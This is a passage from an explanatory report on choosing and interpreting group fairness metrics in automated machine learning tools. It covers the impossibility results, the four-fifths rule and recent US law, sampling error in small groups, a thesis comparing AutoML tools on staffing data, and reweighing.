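A better model or a cleverer adjustment usually can't remove the conflict, because the rates depend on one another. Take a group of $N$ applicants, of whom a share $p$ is suitable, so that $p$ is the base rate. A model with a true positive rate of $TPR$ selects $TPR \times pN$ suitable people. Let $PPV$ (positive predictive value) be its precision, the share of selected people who are suitable. For every suitable person selected, there are then $(1-PPV)/PPV$ unsuitable ones. With a precision of 80%, for example, that is 0.2/0.8, or one unsuitable person for every four suitable ones. The number of unsuitable people selected is therefore:

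$$FP = TPR \times pN \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

The group has $(1-p)N$ unsuitable applicants, and dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

Suppose the firm wants a true positive rate and a precision of 80% in both groups. The last two factors are then 0.25 and 0.8, and only the base rate differs. In group A, where $p$ is 0.5, the false positive rate must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. In group B, where $p$ is 0.3, it must be 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6%. The model would then satisfy predictive parity and equal opportunity but violate equalized odds, because an unsuitable applicant from group A would be more than twice as likely to get through as one from group B.

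The next table shows three versions of the model for group B. Each selects 240 of the 300 suitable people, and group A's results are unchanged.

| | Unsuitable people selected | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, for comparison | 100 of 500 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, original model | 140 of 700 | 38% | 20% | 63% |
| Group B, equal precision | 60 of 700 | 30% | 8.6% | 80% |
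| Group B, equal selection rates | 260 of 700 | 50% | 37% | 48% |

Each version matches group A on one of the three rates and differs on the other two. Equalising precision lowers the disparate impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.60, and equalising selection rates lowers precision from 63% to 48%.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation between the rates in 2016. In the same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for models that give each person a risk score instead of a yes or no. Both papers followed a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found the program wrongly labelled Black people high-risk far more often than White people. Northpointe, which made the program,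 replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the data, and the formula predicts this gap in wrong labels when precision is equal and one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending.

The conflict disappears when the base rates are equal, because $p/(1-p)$ is then the same for both groups. In an example from Ruf and Detyniecki, a third of the insurance claims from men and a third of those from women are fraudulent. If the model catches 67% of the fraudulent claims in each group and wrongly flags 17% of the honest ones, its precision and the share of claims it flags are also equal across the groups. The conflict also disappears when prediction is perfect, because all error rates are then zero. For the metrics in the formula, it is enough that the model never selects an unsuitable person, even if it misses some suitable ones. With either kind of model, demographic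 parity would still fail if the base rates differed. Neither equal base rates nor error-free models are common in practice.

These results rule out exact equality, but most tools allow some inequality. If the hiring model selected 264 of the 300 suitable people in group B instead of 240, and still selected 140 unsuitable people, its selection rate there would be 40.4% and its precision 65%. The ratios of group B's selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision to group A's would then all be above 0.8, so the model would pass every check.

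That leeway shrinks as base rates move apart. If group B had only 100 suitable people, a model that selected all of them could select at most 25% of the 900 unsuitable ones before the ratio between group A's 20% false positive rate and group B's fell below 0.8. That makes 325 selections out of 1,000, or 0.65 times group A's selection rate. No model could then pass every check at 0.8 unless the results for group A also changed.

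A model can satisfy more than one group fairness metric at once. Every model that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, and the last row of the table above satisfies both equal opportunity and demographic parity. Some tutorials overstate the conflict between metrics, such as Dataiku's *Evaluating group fairness*, which tells users that they cannot optimise a model for more than one at once.

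### What each metric assumes

Researchers sort group fairness metrics into three families, as *Fairmetrics* (2025), a paper on a package for the programming language R, explains. The families differ in which information must be unrelated to a person's group. In the notation used for the hiring model, $R$ is the prediction, $Y$ the recorded outcome and $G$ the group, and the symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of":

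- *Independence*, $R \perp G$: the group tells us nothing about the prediction. Demographic parity belongs here.
- *Separation*, $R \perp G \mid Y$: among people with the same recorded outcome, the group tells us nothing about the prediction. This is equalized odds, and equal opportunity is the half of it that concerns suitable people.
- *Sufficiency*, $Y \perp G \mid R$: among people with the same prediction, the group tells us nothing about the recorded outcome. Predictive parity is the half of it that concerns the people selected.

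Independence is the only family of metrics that doesn't use the recorded outcome $Y$. The other two families do, so a model that has learned a prejudice from its labels can still score well on their metrics. The hiring model did so when interviewers had wrongly marked suitable members of group B as unsuitable.

Biased labels can reverse which group a metric identifies as disadvantaged, as an example from AWS shows. A model approves loans for 60 of 100 middle-aged applicants and 30 of 50 others, or 60% of each group. One of Clarify's metrics divides the number of approvals in each group's records by the number the model predicts, then subtracts the others' ratio from the middle-aged applicants' ratio. If the records contain 70 approvals for middle-aged applicants and 20 for the others, the ratios are 1.17 and 0.67. The difference is +0.5, which AWS interprets as possible bias against middle-aged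 applicants. If the model's decisions stay the same but the records contain 50 and 40 approvals, the difference is −0.5, which AWS interprets as possible bias against the others.

AWS notes that the calculation assumes the recorded outcomes are unbiased. Suppose the records contain 70 approvals for middle-aged people and 20 for everyone else because loan officers used to favour middle-aged people. The metric would then report bias against the group that the officers had favoured.

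Weerts and colleagues call metrics such as equalized odds "bias-preserving" because optimising for them keeps the recorded state of affairs as far as possible. Demographic parity is "bias-transforming" because it requires changing that state when base rates differ. Ruf and Detyniecki connect the choice to two views of a difference in the data, such as 50% suitable applicants in one group and 30% in another. The difference is real if "what you see is what you get", but must come from faulty records or past injustice if "we're all equal".

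Demographic parity avoids relying on biased labels, but it doesn't measure whom the model selects within a group. Weerts and colleagues give an example from earlier research in which an employer could satisfy the metric by inviting the least qualified women to interviews. Few of them would get the job, but the metric would still show perfect parity. Equal selection rates in the hiring table have the same weakness, because all 120 extra people selected from group B are unsuitable.

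Predictive parity has a different gap, since it doesn't count the suitable people a model rejects. If the hiring model selected only 30 people from group B, 24 of them suitable, its precision there would be 80%, the same as in group A. But it would have found only 24 of the 300 suitable people in group B, or 8%.

A tool can also make groups equal by treating the better-off group worse. For example, it could equalise false positive rates by raising the rate for the group with the lower one, which helps neither group.

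| Metric | What the user must accept | What a model that passes can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rates should be equal even if recorded base rates differ | Select the wrong people from one group |
| Equal opportunity | The records correctly identify suitable people | Select far more unsuitable people from one group |
| Equalized odds | The records correctly identify both suitable and unsuitable people | Select one group much less often |
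| Predictive parity | The records are correct for the people selected | Overlook most of the suitable people in one group |

### Applying the choice to hiring, lending and medicine

Four questions help to narrow the choice:

- Are the recorded outcomes trustworthy?
- Who is harmed by each kind of error?
- Is there a fixed number of places, so that selecting one person means rejecting another?
- Does the law require or forbid a particular kind of equality?

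In hiring, the recorded outcomes are often human judgements, which makes them the weakest part of the data. Demographic parity is then the safest main check because it doesn't use those outcomes. DataRobot selects it for a hiring model in its walkthrough, and US guidelines on employee selection also compare selection rates. If the firm has a more objective measure of performance, such as sales, it can add equal opportunity to check whether the model rejects good candidates from one group more often than those from another.

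The number of jobs is usually fixed, so selecting more people from one group means selecting fewer from the other. If the firm in the example has 880 places and wants equal selection rates, it must select 440 people from each group, 60 fewer from group A and 60 more from group B. A failed check gives the firm a reason to examine how it recorded suitability, but it does not prove that such a change is right, because the 12-point gap could reflect real differences in qualifications.

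Lending has better labels because repayment is a fact, although the bank observes it only for people it lent to. Most banks also don't have a fixed number of loans to give, so they can approve more good borrowers from one group without taking loans away from another. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest comparing true positive rates, the share of creditworthy applicants in each group whom the bank approves. Wrongful rejections harm the applicants, who usually can't prove that the bank was wrong.

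But a loan doesn't benefit someone who can't repay it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that the moral meaning of the standard metrics is unclear, and proposes that developers first define how much a decision benefits or harms the people it affects. A bank that did this would also compare precision, because lower precision in one group means that a larger share of its approved borrowers default. If the model sets interest rates instead of approving or rejecting people, calibration is more relevant. It requires that people with the same predicted risk default equally often in every group. The online lender that overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk failed this requirement.

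In medical screening, base rates can differ for good reasons. About 99% of breast cancer occurs in women, as Ruf and Detyniecki point out, so a model that sent equal shares of men and women for further tests would be useless. Laboratory tests can confirm whether a tumour is malignant, so the labels are reliable for patients who have a biopsy. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary test, so the true positive rate matters most and equal opportunity is a sensible main metric. If the follow-up test is risky, false positives matter as well, and equalized odds fits better.

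Medical labels are not always this good. Patients the model doesn't flag may never have a biopsy, so the hospital has to look for cancers that appear later. If the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for illness, as cost was in the American health-care case, error-based metrics can't reveal the problem.

### An example that fails under EU law

The law can override the other answers. DataRobot illustrates predictive parity with the example of insurers that consider it ethical to charge men more than women because they see men as more reckless drivers. The company suggests that the model should charge men the correct amount for their risk, even if women pay a different amount.

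In the European Union, insurers can't use a customer's sex to set the premium for a new contract, however good their statistics are. A 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services stopped insurers from letting sex affect individual premiums, but allowed countries to make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a decisive factor in the risk. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception with effect from 21 December 2012.

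Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, men's claims average €600 a year and women's €400, and nothing else in the data explains the difference. Premiums of €600 and €400 would match each group's risk but would be illegal; the legal premium is €500 for everyone. Women then pay €100 more than their average claims and men €100 less, so the lawful model fails the test recommended in the example.

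Insurers may still use information related to sex if it is a real risk factor in its own right, such as engine size, which the European Commission's guidance on the ruling mentions. Men may therefore still pay more on average. An insurer can calculate predictive parity to understand its prices, but it can't use sex to improve the score. A questionnaire that recommended this metric without asking where the insurer operates could lead a non-expert to build an unlawful model.

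### Whether a decision tree can choose

Several organisations have tried to turn such questions into a procedure. The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains a testing toolkit from Singapore, publishes a guide for beginners with three questions:

1. What do you consider fair: equal representation, a focus on wrong predictions, or a focus on correct predictions?
2. Whose situation concerns you more: qualified or unqualified people, and those who receive the opportunity or those who don't?
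3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

The foundation adapted these questions from the Aequitas Fairness Tree, a diagram by University of Chicago researchers that Dataiku also recommends as a starting point. In the guide's hiring example, the user focuses on correct predictions and on qualified people who receive the opportunity. A person makes the final decision, so the answer to the last question is no, and the resulting metric is equal true positive rates. The last question determines whether the metric should divide by the people who are actually qualified or by those the model selected, so a yes would presumably lead to equal precision. The hiring model passes the check for equal true positive rates with a ratio of 1.00 but fails the one for equal precision with 0.79, so its verdict would depend on whether a recruiter reviews the results.

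None of the guide's three questions covers label quality, although its example needs such a question. The example model predicts whether a person will get the job, so its labels are past hiring decisions. A user who follows the guide would check whether the model agrees with past recruiters equally often in each group. The guide also swaps the definitions of the false positive rate and the false negative rate, a mistake that beginners are unlikely to notice.

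The Fairness Compass, a longer decision tree by Ruf and Detyniecki, does cover label quality. Its main steps are:

1. If a law or policy requires equal representation, choose demographic parity or equal numbers.
2. If the groups have equal base rates, or the organisation wants to treat them as equal, choose demographic parity.
3. If there are no reliable recorded outcomes and no way to correct them, choose demographic parity.
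4. Otherwise, compare precision if a positive prediction harms the person, as in a fraud investigation, and true positive rates if it helps.
5. Decide whether both kinds of error matter, which separates equalized odds from equal opportunity.

For a hiring model trained on past decisions, the Compass leads to demographic parity, while the AI Verify questions lead to equal true positive rates. In the running example, one of these metrics shows bias and the other does not, so the user's choice of decision tree can matter as much as the choice of metric.

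The Compass can lead users to a metric that misses differences in error rates between groups. Ruf and Detyniecki mention diabetes as a disease with equal base rates in women and men, and in that case the decision tree leads to demographic parity by the second step. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men have diabetes, and a model flags 100 people in each group. If 90 of the flagged women but only 50 of the flagged men have the disease, the selection rates are equal even though the model has missed half of the men with diabetes and only a tenth of the women. Checking equal opportunity would reveal this gap, but a user following the tree would have stopped at demographic parity.

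Ruf and Detyniecki call the selection a "simple, straightforward procedure" once the user has answered the questions, but add that other people could reach a different result for the same case. Weerts and colleagues are more sceptical and consider the choice of metric an open research problem, because it depends on what caused a disparity and on the consequences of errors. They also see a tension between guiding users and not oversimplifying ethical questions, but they still prefer using limited metrics to ignoring fairness.

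More recent work does not settle the dispute. RDocumentation's *fairness_selection* describes an R package function that recommends a metric based on the user's answers to questions meant to require no statistical background. But *I think this is fair* (2025) reports that only six of 26 participants who focused on fair outcomes chose the same metric for every feature they considered. That is hard to reconcile with a tool that recommends one metric for a whole project. Narayanan avoided the choice by calculating all the metrics together, but then had to decide how to combine them into one rating.

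The sceptics have the better case against treating a tree's answer as final, since two published trees disagree about something as common as hiring. The questions are still useful, especially those about labels and errors, because they make users state assumptions they might otherwise overlook. The Compass lets users record their reason for each answer, and Dataiku's tutorial *Model fairness metrics* has them write down their chosen metric and reasoning before they train a model. Doing this before training matters because someone who has seen all the hiring model's scores can pick a metric that it passes.

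## Reading the score: thresholds, small groups and misleading passes

Once the user has chosen a metric, the tool compares the score with a threshold and reports a pass or a fail. The hiring model's disparate impact ratio is 0.76, so it fails at the usual threshold of 0.8. If it selected 20 more of the 1,000 applicants from group B, it would pass. Because so few selections can change the result, it matters where the threshold comes from and how precisely the score can be measured.

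### Where 0.8 comes from

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which advise employers on hiring tests. The guidelines' four-fifths rule compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest, the agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The rule helps agencies with limited resources decide which employers to look at more closely. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, call it an "initial screening tool".

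A court considers more than whether the ratio is below 0.8. The person suing must first show a disparity, usually with a statistical test, and link it to a particular practice. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. An employer whose defence succeeds can still lose if another practice would have served the same purpose with less harm to the group. This approach goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court required employers to prove that their tests relate to job performance.

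Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that a ratio below 0.8 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Two examples show why courts give more weight to statistical tests:

- A firm hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.60, but if hiring had nothing to do with sex, a gap at least this large would still occur about 65% of the time.
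- A firm hires 500 of 1,000 men and 425 of 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.85, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times.

The first firm fails the four-fifths rule on almost no evidence, and the second passes despite a gap that chance can hardly explain.

DataRobot's reference page wrongly says that a company that interviews 80% of men and 40% of women "violates this law", and advises interviewing at least 64% of women to fix the problem. A ratio of 0.5 would be a good reason to investigate, but no law sets 0.8 as the limit, and a company that reached 64% could still be sued. The guidelines are not binding law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan that it can issue binding rules under the main statute only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

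### How the rule became a software setting

Watkins and colleagues trace how computer scientists turned the guideline into a metric, and object to several of the changes. The metric treats evidence of disparate impact as the definition of it, and applies a rule about jobs to any decision, including loans and medical care. It also compares each group with the majority group instead of the group with the highest rate, so it can miss a model that favours a minority unless the tool also has an upper limit, as AutoAI does.

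In a February 2022 survey by Watkins and colleagues, six of the seven fairness toolkits suggested a threshold of 80%. Fairlearn was the exception, and the researchers praise its developers for that. But they also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, finding none, took 80% from another toolkit.

The Aequitas toolkit also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, such as the false positive rate. The guideline covers only selection rates, so it doesn't support this use. False positive rates of 2% and 1.5% have a ratio of 0.75 and would fail, although they differ by only five people in every 1,000 unsuitable applicants. The hiring model's predictive parity ratio of 0.79 also fails because it is below 0.8, but nobody derived that limit for precision.

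DataRobot uses a threshold of 0.8 for every metric unless the user enters another number. The default is convenient for non-experts, but it can look like an official standard. A user could instead ask how large a gap would do serious harm in the decision being made, and set the threshold before seeing the score.

New York City requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor groups people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software produces scores, the auditor compares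 the share of each group that scores above the median.

This law therefore lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. The audit does not protect the employer from a discrimination claim, and the published figure could be used as evidence in one. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

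### US federal policy since 2025

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, the legal idea behind the four-fifths rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate it as far as possible. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office objected that the guidelines allow liability based on "disparate effects alone" and push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, the law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate-impact discrimination cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

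The EEOC plans to withdraw the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had not yet issued the rule, but the agency's agenda projected a final version in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The withdrawal would not stop other federal agencies from applying the guidelines.

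The statute has not changed. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act still protect workers, including when employers use AI. Workers can sue under these provisions even if the agency does not act. But the courts may narrow them. In October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about race in middle school admissions, and the decision could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. A US employer should therefore not treat a pass at 0.8 as legal protection or assume that a fail no longer matters.

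### How often a fair model fails by chance

A score comes from a limited number of people, so it would differ somewhat with another set of applicants. DataRobot therefore shows some groups in grey instead of marking them as passing or failing. According to DataRobot's *Per-Class Bias*, a group turns grey if it has fewer than 100 rows. The other condition is unclearly worded, but it appears to cover groups of 100 to 1,000 rows that are less than 10% the size of the largest group.

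To see whether 100 people are enough, suppose that a model selects people from two groups at the same underlying rate $p$, and that the larger group is so big that its measured rate is almost exactly $p$. The smaller group has $n$ members, and the model selects $X$ of them. The fair model fails if $X/n$ is less than $0.8p$, so the chance of a false alarm is:

$$P(X < 0.8\,p\,n), \quad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p)$$

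With 100 people and a selection rate of 30%, the expected number of selections is 30. The model fails if it selects 23 or fewer, which happens by chance about 8% of the time. The table shows the chance of a false alarm for other cases.

| People in the smaller group | Selection rate 50% | Selection rate 30% | Selection rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 14% | 25% |
| 100 | 2% | 8% | 21% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1% |

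The selection rate matters as much as the size of the group. At a rate of 10%, the model is expected to select 10 of 100 people, so three fewer selections are enough to fail the check. DataRobot's rule does not account for the selection rate. It would show a group of 100 in colour next to a group of 900, although a fair model with a 10% selection rate would fail the check about one time in five with groups of these sizes. It would turn a group of 900 grey next to one of 10,000, although the chance of a false alarm is then under 2%.

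Chance can also hide bias. If the model selects 30% of the larger group and 21% of the smaller one in the long run, the true ratio is 0.70. With 100 people in the smaller group, the model would still pass the fairness check about a quarter of the time.

The table understates the uncertainty because it treats the larger group's rate as known. If both groups have 100 members and the model selects 30% of each in the long run, the second group's observed rate falls below 0.8 times the first group's about 15% of the time. A tool that always divides the smaller rate by the larger would report bias about 30% of the time, because either group can have the lower rate by chance.

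Metrics based on errors use even fewer people. Equal opportunity counts only the suitable members of a group. If a group has 120 members and 12 are suitable, one more person selected or missed changes the true positive rate by about 8 percentage points. DataRobot would still show this group in colour unless another group had more than 1,200 members. Testing on held-out data leaves fewer people still. AutoAI holds back 10% of the rows, so a group needs about 1,000 members in the full table to have 100 in the test.

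In very small groups, a single selection can change the ratio of selection rates sharply. Briscoe and Gebremedhin give an example in which an employer promotes none of 6 people in one group and none of 18 in another. The ratio of promotion rates is zero divided by zero, which they treat as 1 because the rates are equal. If each group gains one person and the employer promotes both, the rates become 1/7 and 1/19 and the ratio rises to 2.71.

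### Why comparing with the best group exaggerates gaps

DataRobot divides each group's score by the highest one, as the four-fifths rule does. With several groups, this makes a fair model look worse than it is, because the highest measured rate is usually above that group's true rate by chance.

Suppose a model selects 30% of each of five groups in the long run, and the check covers 100 people from each. On average, the highest of the five measured rates will be about 35% and the lowest about 25%, for a ratio of about 0.7. The model is fair by this metric, yet it would fail a 0.8 threshold about four times in five. A user who splits the data by both sex and ethnicity can have more than five groups.

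Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many common summaries of the differences between groups treat random variation as disparity. As a result, a characteristic with many small categories can seem to cause more unfairness than one with two large categories. They propose a corrected measure of how much groups vary, which subtracts the variation expected from chance. On one real dataset, the differences between groups were statistically significant under the usual measure but not under the corrected one.

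Choosing the reference group in advance avoids part of the problem because the tool doesn't search for the luckiest group. It doesn't help if the user later picks the lowest of several ratios, or if the reference group is small.

### What confidence intervals and significance tests add

A confidence interval gives a range of ratios that fit the data. For selection rates $r_a$ and $r_b$ in groups of $n_a$ and $n_b$ people, an approximate 95% interval for the logarithm of the ratio is:

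$$\ln\frac{r_b}{r_a} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-r_a}{n_a r_a} + \frac{1-r_b}{n_b r_b}}$$

For the hiring model, with 1,000 people in each group, converting back from logarithms gives a range from 0.69 to 0.84. The range excludes 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But it includes 0.8, so even 2,000 applicants are too few to be sure which side of the threshold the model is on. With 100 people in each group and the same rates, the range would be 0.55 to 1.04, which is consistent with anything from a severe disparity to none. A tool that shows only "0.76, fail" would show the same result for both sample sizes.

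A significance test calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Analysts often treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. H2O's library prints a p-value beside each ratio. In its mortgage example, the 884 women in one racial group had a ratio of 0.81, just above the ratio threshold, but the p-value is about 6 × 10⁻³¹, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. For a group of 16 men with a ratio of 0.88, the p-value is 0.28, so the lower rate could easily be due to chance.

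The p-value depends on the number of people as well as the size of the gap, so it does not replace the ratio. With 100,000 people in each group, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49% is statistically significant, although the ratio is 0.98. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. The mortgage example compares 13 combinations of race and sex with white men. If the model were fair to all of them, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 nearly half the time.

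H2O can also rank models by the lowest ratio among the groups whose difference is statistically significant. This prevents a chance result in a group of 16 people from determining the ranking. But it can hide real harm to that group, because with 16 people only a very large gap is significant. More data is the best remedy. If the organisation can't get more, someone can at least read the individual cases.

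### Moving the decision threshold

Many models calculate a probability and then turn it into a yes or no using a cut-off called the decision threshold, which is separate from the fairness threshold. DataRobot sets the decision threshold at 0.5 by default and recalculates the fairness scores when the user changes it. Only prediction balance stays the same, because it uses the probabilities themselves.

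Suppose that the hiring model gives each applicant a probability of being suitable, and that the firm tries three cut-offs:

| Decision threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Difference | Ratio | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 800 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 10 points | 0.88 | Passes |
| 0.5 | 500 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 12 points | 0.76 | Fails |
| 0.7 | 200 of 1,000 | 130 of 1,000 | 7 points | 0.65 | Fails |

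Every row uses the same model and probabilities. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 turns a fail into a pass because the model then selects most people in both groups. Raising it to 0.7 gives the smallest difference but the worst ratio.

The check is useful only at the cut-off the organisation will use. If a firm fills 330 jobs with the applicants who have the highest probabilities, it is in effect using a cut-off of 0.7, whatever the software's setting, so a pass at 0.3 is not evidence that its hiring is fair. New York's audits have the same weakness for software that gives scores. They compare the share of each group that scores above the median, and these shares can be similar even when the shares in the top 10% are very different.

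A default threshold of 0.5 can also prevent DataRobot from calculating fairness scores. If few people in the data have the positive outcome, the model may give nobody a probability above 0.5. DataRobot then advises the user to change the threshold. The user should know which way to move it. In a model that predicts loan default, the positive outcome is "will default", so raising the threshold means approving more loans.

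### Seven tools on six staffing datasets

In the thesis that scored the tools' features, Narayanan also tested the models that the tools build. The test shows how a model can pass a fairness check for the wrong reasons. Narayanan uploaded six public staffing datasets to each of seven tools (all those audited except H2O's studio), ran the automatic search, and used Fairlearn to calculate fairness metrics from the predictions.

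The thesis rates each model as fair, partially biased or highly biased, using limits that depend on the metric. For the difference in selection rates, a value of up to 0.10 is rated fair and a value above 0.20 is rated highly biased. The table shows how often each rating appears in the detailed results.

| What the models predicted | Rows | Groups compared | Fair | Partially biased | Highly biased |
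|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 1,204 | Gender | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Campus recruitment | 215 | Gender | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Promotions | 54,808 | Gender | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Job satisfaction | 500 | City or suburb | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Employees leaving | 1,470 | Gender | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Recruitment (Utrecht dataset) | 4,000 | Gender | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The job-offer row adds up to six because one model has no rating. Of the 42 models, 20 count as fair. No tool produced a fair model on every dataset. AutoGluon came closest, with fair models on five of the six, while DataRobot had three fair models and two highly biased ones.

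#### A perfect score from hiring nobody

The unrated model, Dataiku's, scored zero on all four fairness gaps, which is the best possible result. According to the thesis's remarks on the tools, the model rejected every applicant. A model that rejects everyone selects 0% of women and 0% of men, and 0% of the suitable people in each group, so the differences between the groups are zero.

Elsewhere, the thesis describes the same model's predictions as perfect. The zeros fit the first account better, because perfect predictions would give a zero gap in selection rates only if every gender had received offers at exactly the same rate.

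A user could catch this problem by checking the selection rates or the accuracy. About 49% of the applicants in the data were rejected, so a model that rejects everyone is right only about half the time. A ratio of selection rates would also have revealed the problem, because zero divided by zero is undefined and a tool can't present it as a pass.

The selection rates of FLAML's model for the same data differed by just 0.021 between groups, well within the limit for a fair model, mainly because it selected so few people. In Narayanan's illustration of this problem, a model might hire only 5 of 100 strong applicants from each group.

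#### Perfect predictions on 215 rows

All seven models for campus recruitment were rated fair. Like FLAML's error-free hiring model, described above, those of PyCaret, H2O and Dataiku had no gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates or precision.

The models may have predicted the outcome from the salary column, which is a simpler explanation than Narayanan's suspicion that they memorised their training data. The column is empty for 31.16% of the students, and exactly 31.16% of the students did not get a job. These seem very likely to be the same students, in which case a model can predict who did not get a job from the empty cell. Data scientists call this leakage. The column would be useless in practice, because nobody knows an applicant's future salary before the hiring decision. If a model is nearly 100% accurate on a question as uncertain as who will find a job, the user should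 therefore look for a column that reveals the answer.

The four perfect models also show how much the test data affects the gap in selection rates. On the same students, they would all make the same predictions and have the same gap. But the reported gaps are 0.159 for FLAML, 0.150 for PyCaret, 0.062 for H2O and 0.053 for Dataiku, so the tools must have been scored on different sets of students. That alone moved the gap by more than 10 percentage points and put two of the four models above the thesis's limit of 0.10 for a fair result.

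#### A group that the model left out

On the Utrecht recruitment data, which has three gender categories, DataRobot's model had a gap of 0.823 in true positive rates. The thesis reports that the model left out all applicants recorded as "Other" but found most of the suitable men. None of the tools warned the user about such results.

Even if someone had turned on DataRobot's fairness check, it might not have flagged the group either. If the group made up 2% of the 4,000 applicants, it would have 80 members, and the chart would show it in grey. A user who takes grey to mean "no problem found" would miss a model that selects nobody from such a group. The exact size of the gap is uncertain with so few people, but that result still deserves attention.

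#### Errors and contradictions in the results

The thesis defines the equalized odds gap as the sum of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. Fairlearn, the library used for the calculations, reports the larger of the two by default. For RapidMiner's job-offer model, the two gaps are 0.098 and 0.097, so the thesis's definition gives 0.195 and Fairlearn's gives 0.098. The thesis's limit for a fair model is 0.10, so the model fails under the first definition and passes under the second. Equalized odds scores from two tools are comparable only if both tools use the same definition.

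Some of the published numbers can't be right. For promotions, AutoGluon's equalized odds gap is 0.006, slightly smaller than the 0.007 gap in true positive rates that it includes. A more serious problem is that, on the Utrecht data, the gaps in precision and in true positive rates are almost identical for all four code libraries, and both are 0.823 for DataRobot. Two different measures rarely agree that closely for five models, so the precision column may repeat the true positive rate gaps by mistake.

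The ratings don't always follow the thesis's limits either. RapidMiner's campus recruitment model counts as fair even though its equalized odds gap of 0.247 and precision gap of 0.129 exceed the limits of 0.10 and 0.05. The count of 20 fair models is therefore only a rough guide. The models that selected nobody or left out a whole group are more informative, because those failures don't depend on the exact limits.

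The results also can't show which product is fairest. Narayanan reports one set of figures for each tool and dataset, with no range for how much they would vary between runs. The search involves chance, and so does the choice of test data, as the four perfect models show. A sound comparison would give every tool the same training and test rows and repeat the experiment many times, as Simões and Correia did. Even then, a good average would not guarantee a fair model for a particular employer, whose applicants and records differ from those in the public datasets.

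## Having the tool reduce the bias it finds

When a model fails the fairness check, some tools can try to reduce the bias. They give some rows more weight before training, change some predictions after training, or make fairness part of the search for a model. All of these methods target the metric the user picked, and a model can score better on that metric while treating people worse in ways the metric does not measure.

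### Giving some rows more weight

Reweighing leaves every row of the table unchanged but alters how much each row counts in training. In the hiring data, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are suitable, so a model can learn that anything associated with group A predicts suitability. The weights remove the link between group and outcome. The standard formula, from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, gives everyone in group $g$ with recorded outcome $y$ this weight:

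$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\ Y=y)}$$

Each person's weight is the share of the table that people with the same group and outcome would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share they actually make up. Half of the 2,000 applicants belong to group A, and 800, or 40%, are suitable. If group and suitability were unrelated, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the table, or 400 people, would be suitable members of group A. There are 500, so each gets a weight of 400/500, or 0.8.

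| | People in the table | People if group and outcome were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, suitable | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Group A, unsuitable | 500 | 600 | 1.20 |
| Group B, suitable | 300 | 400 | 1.33 |
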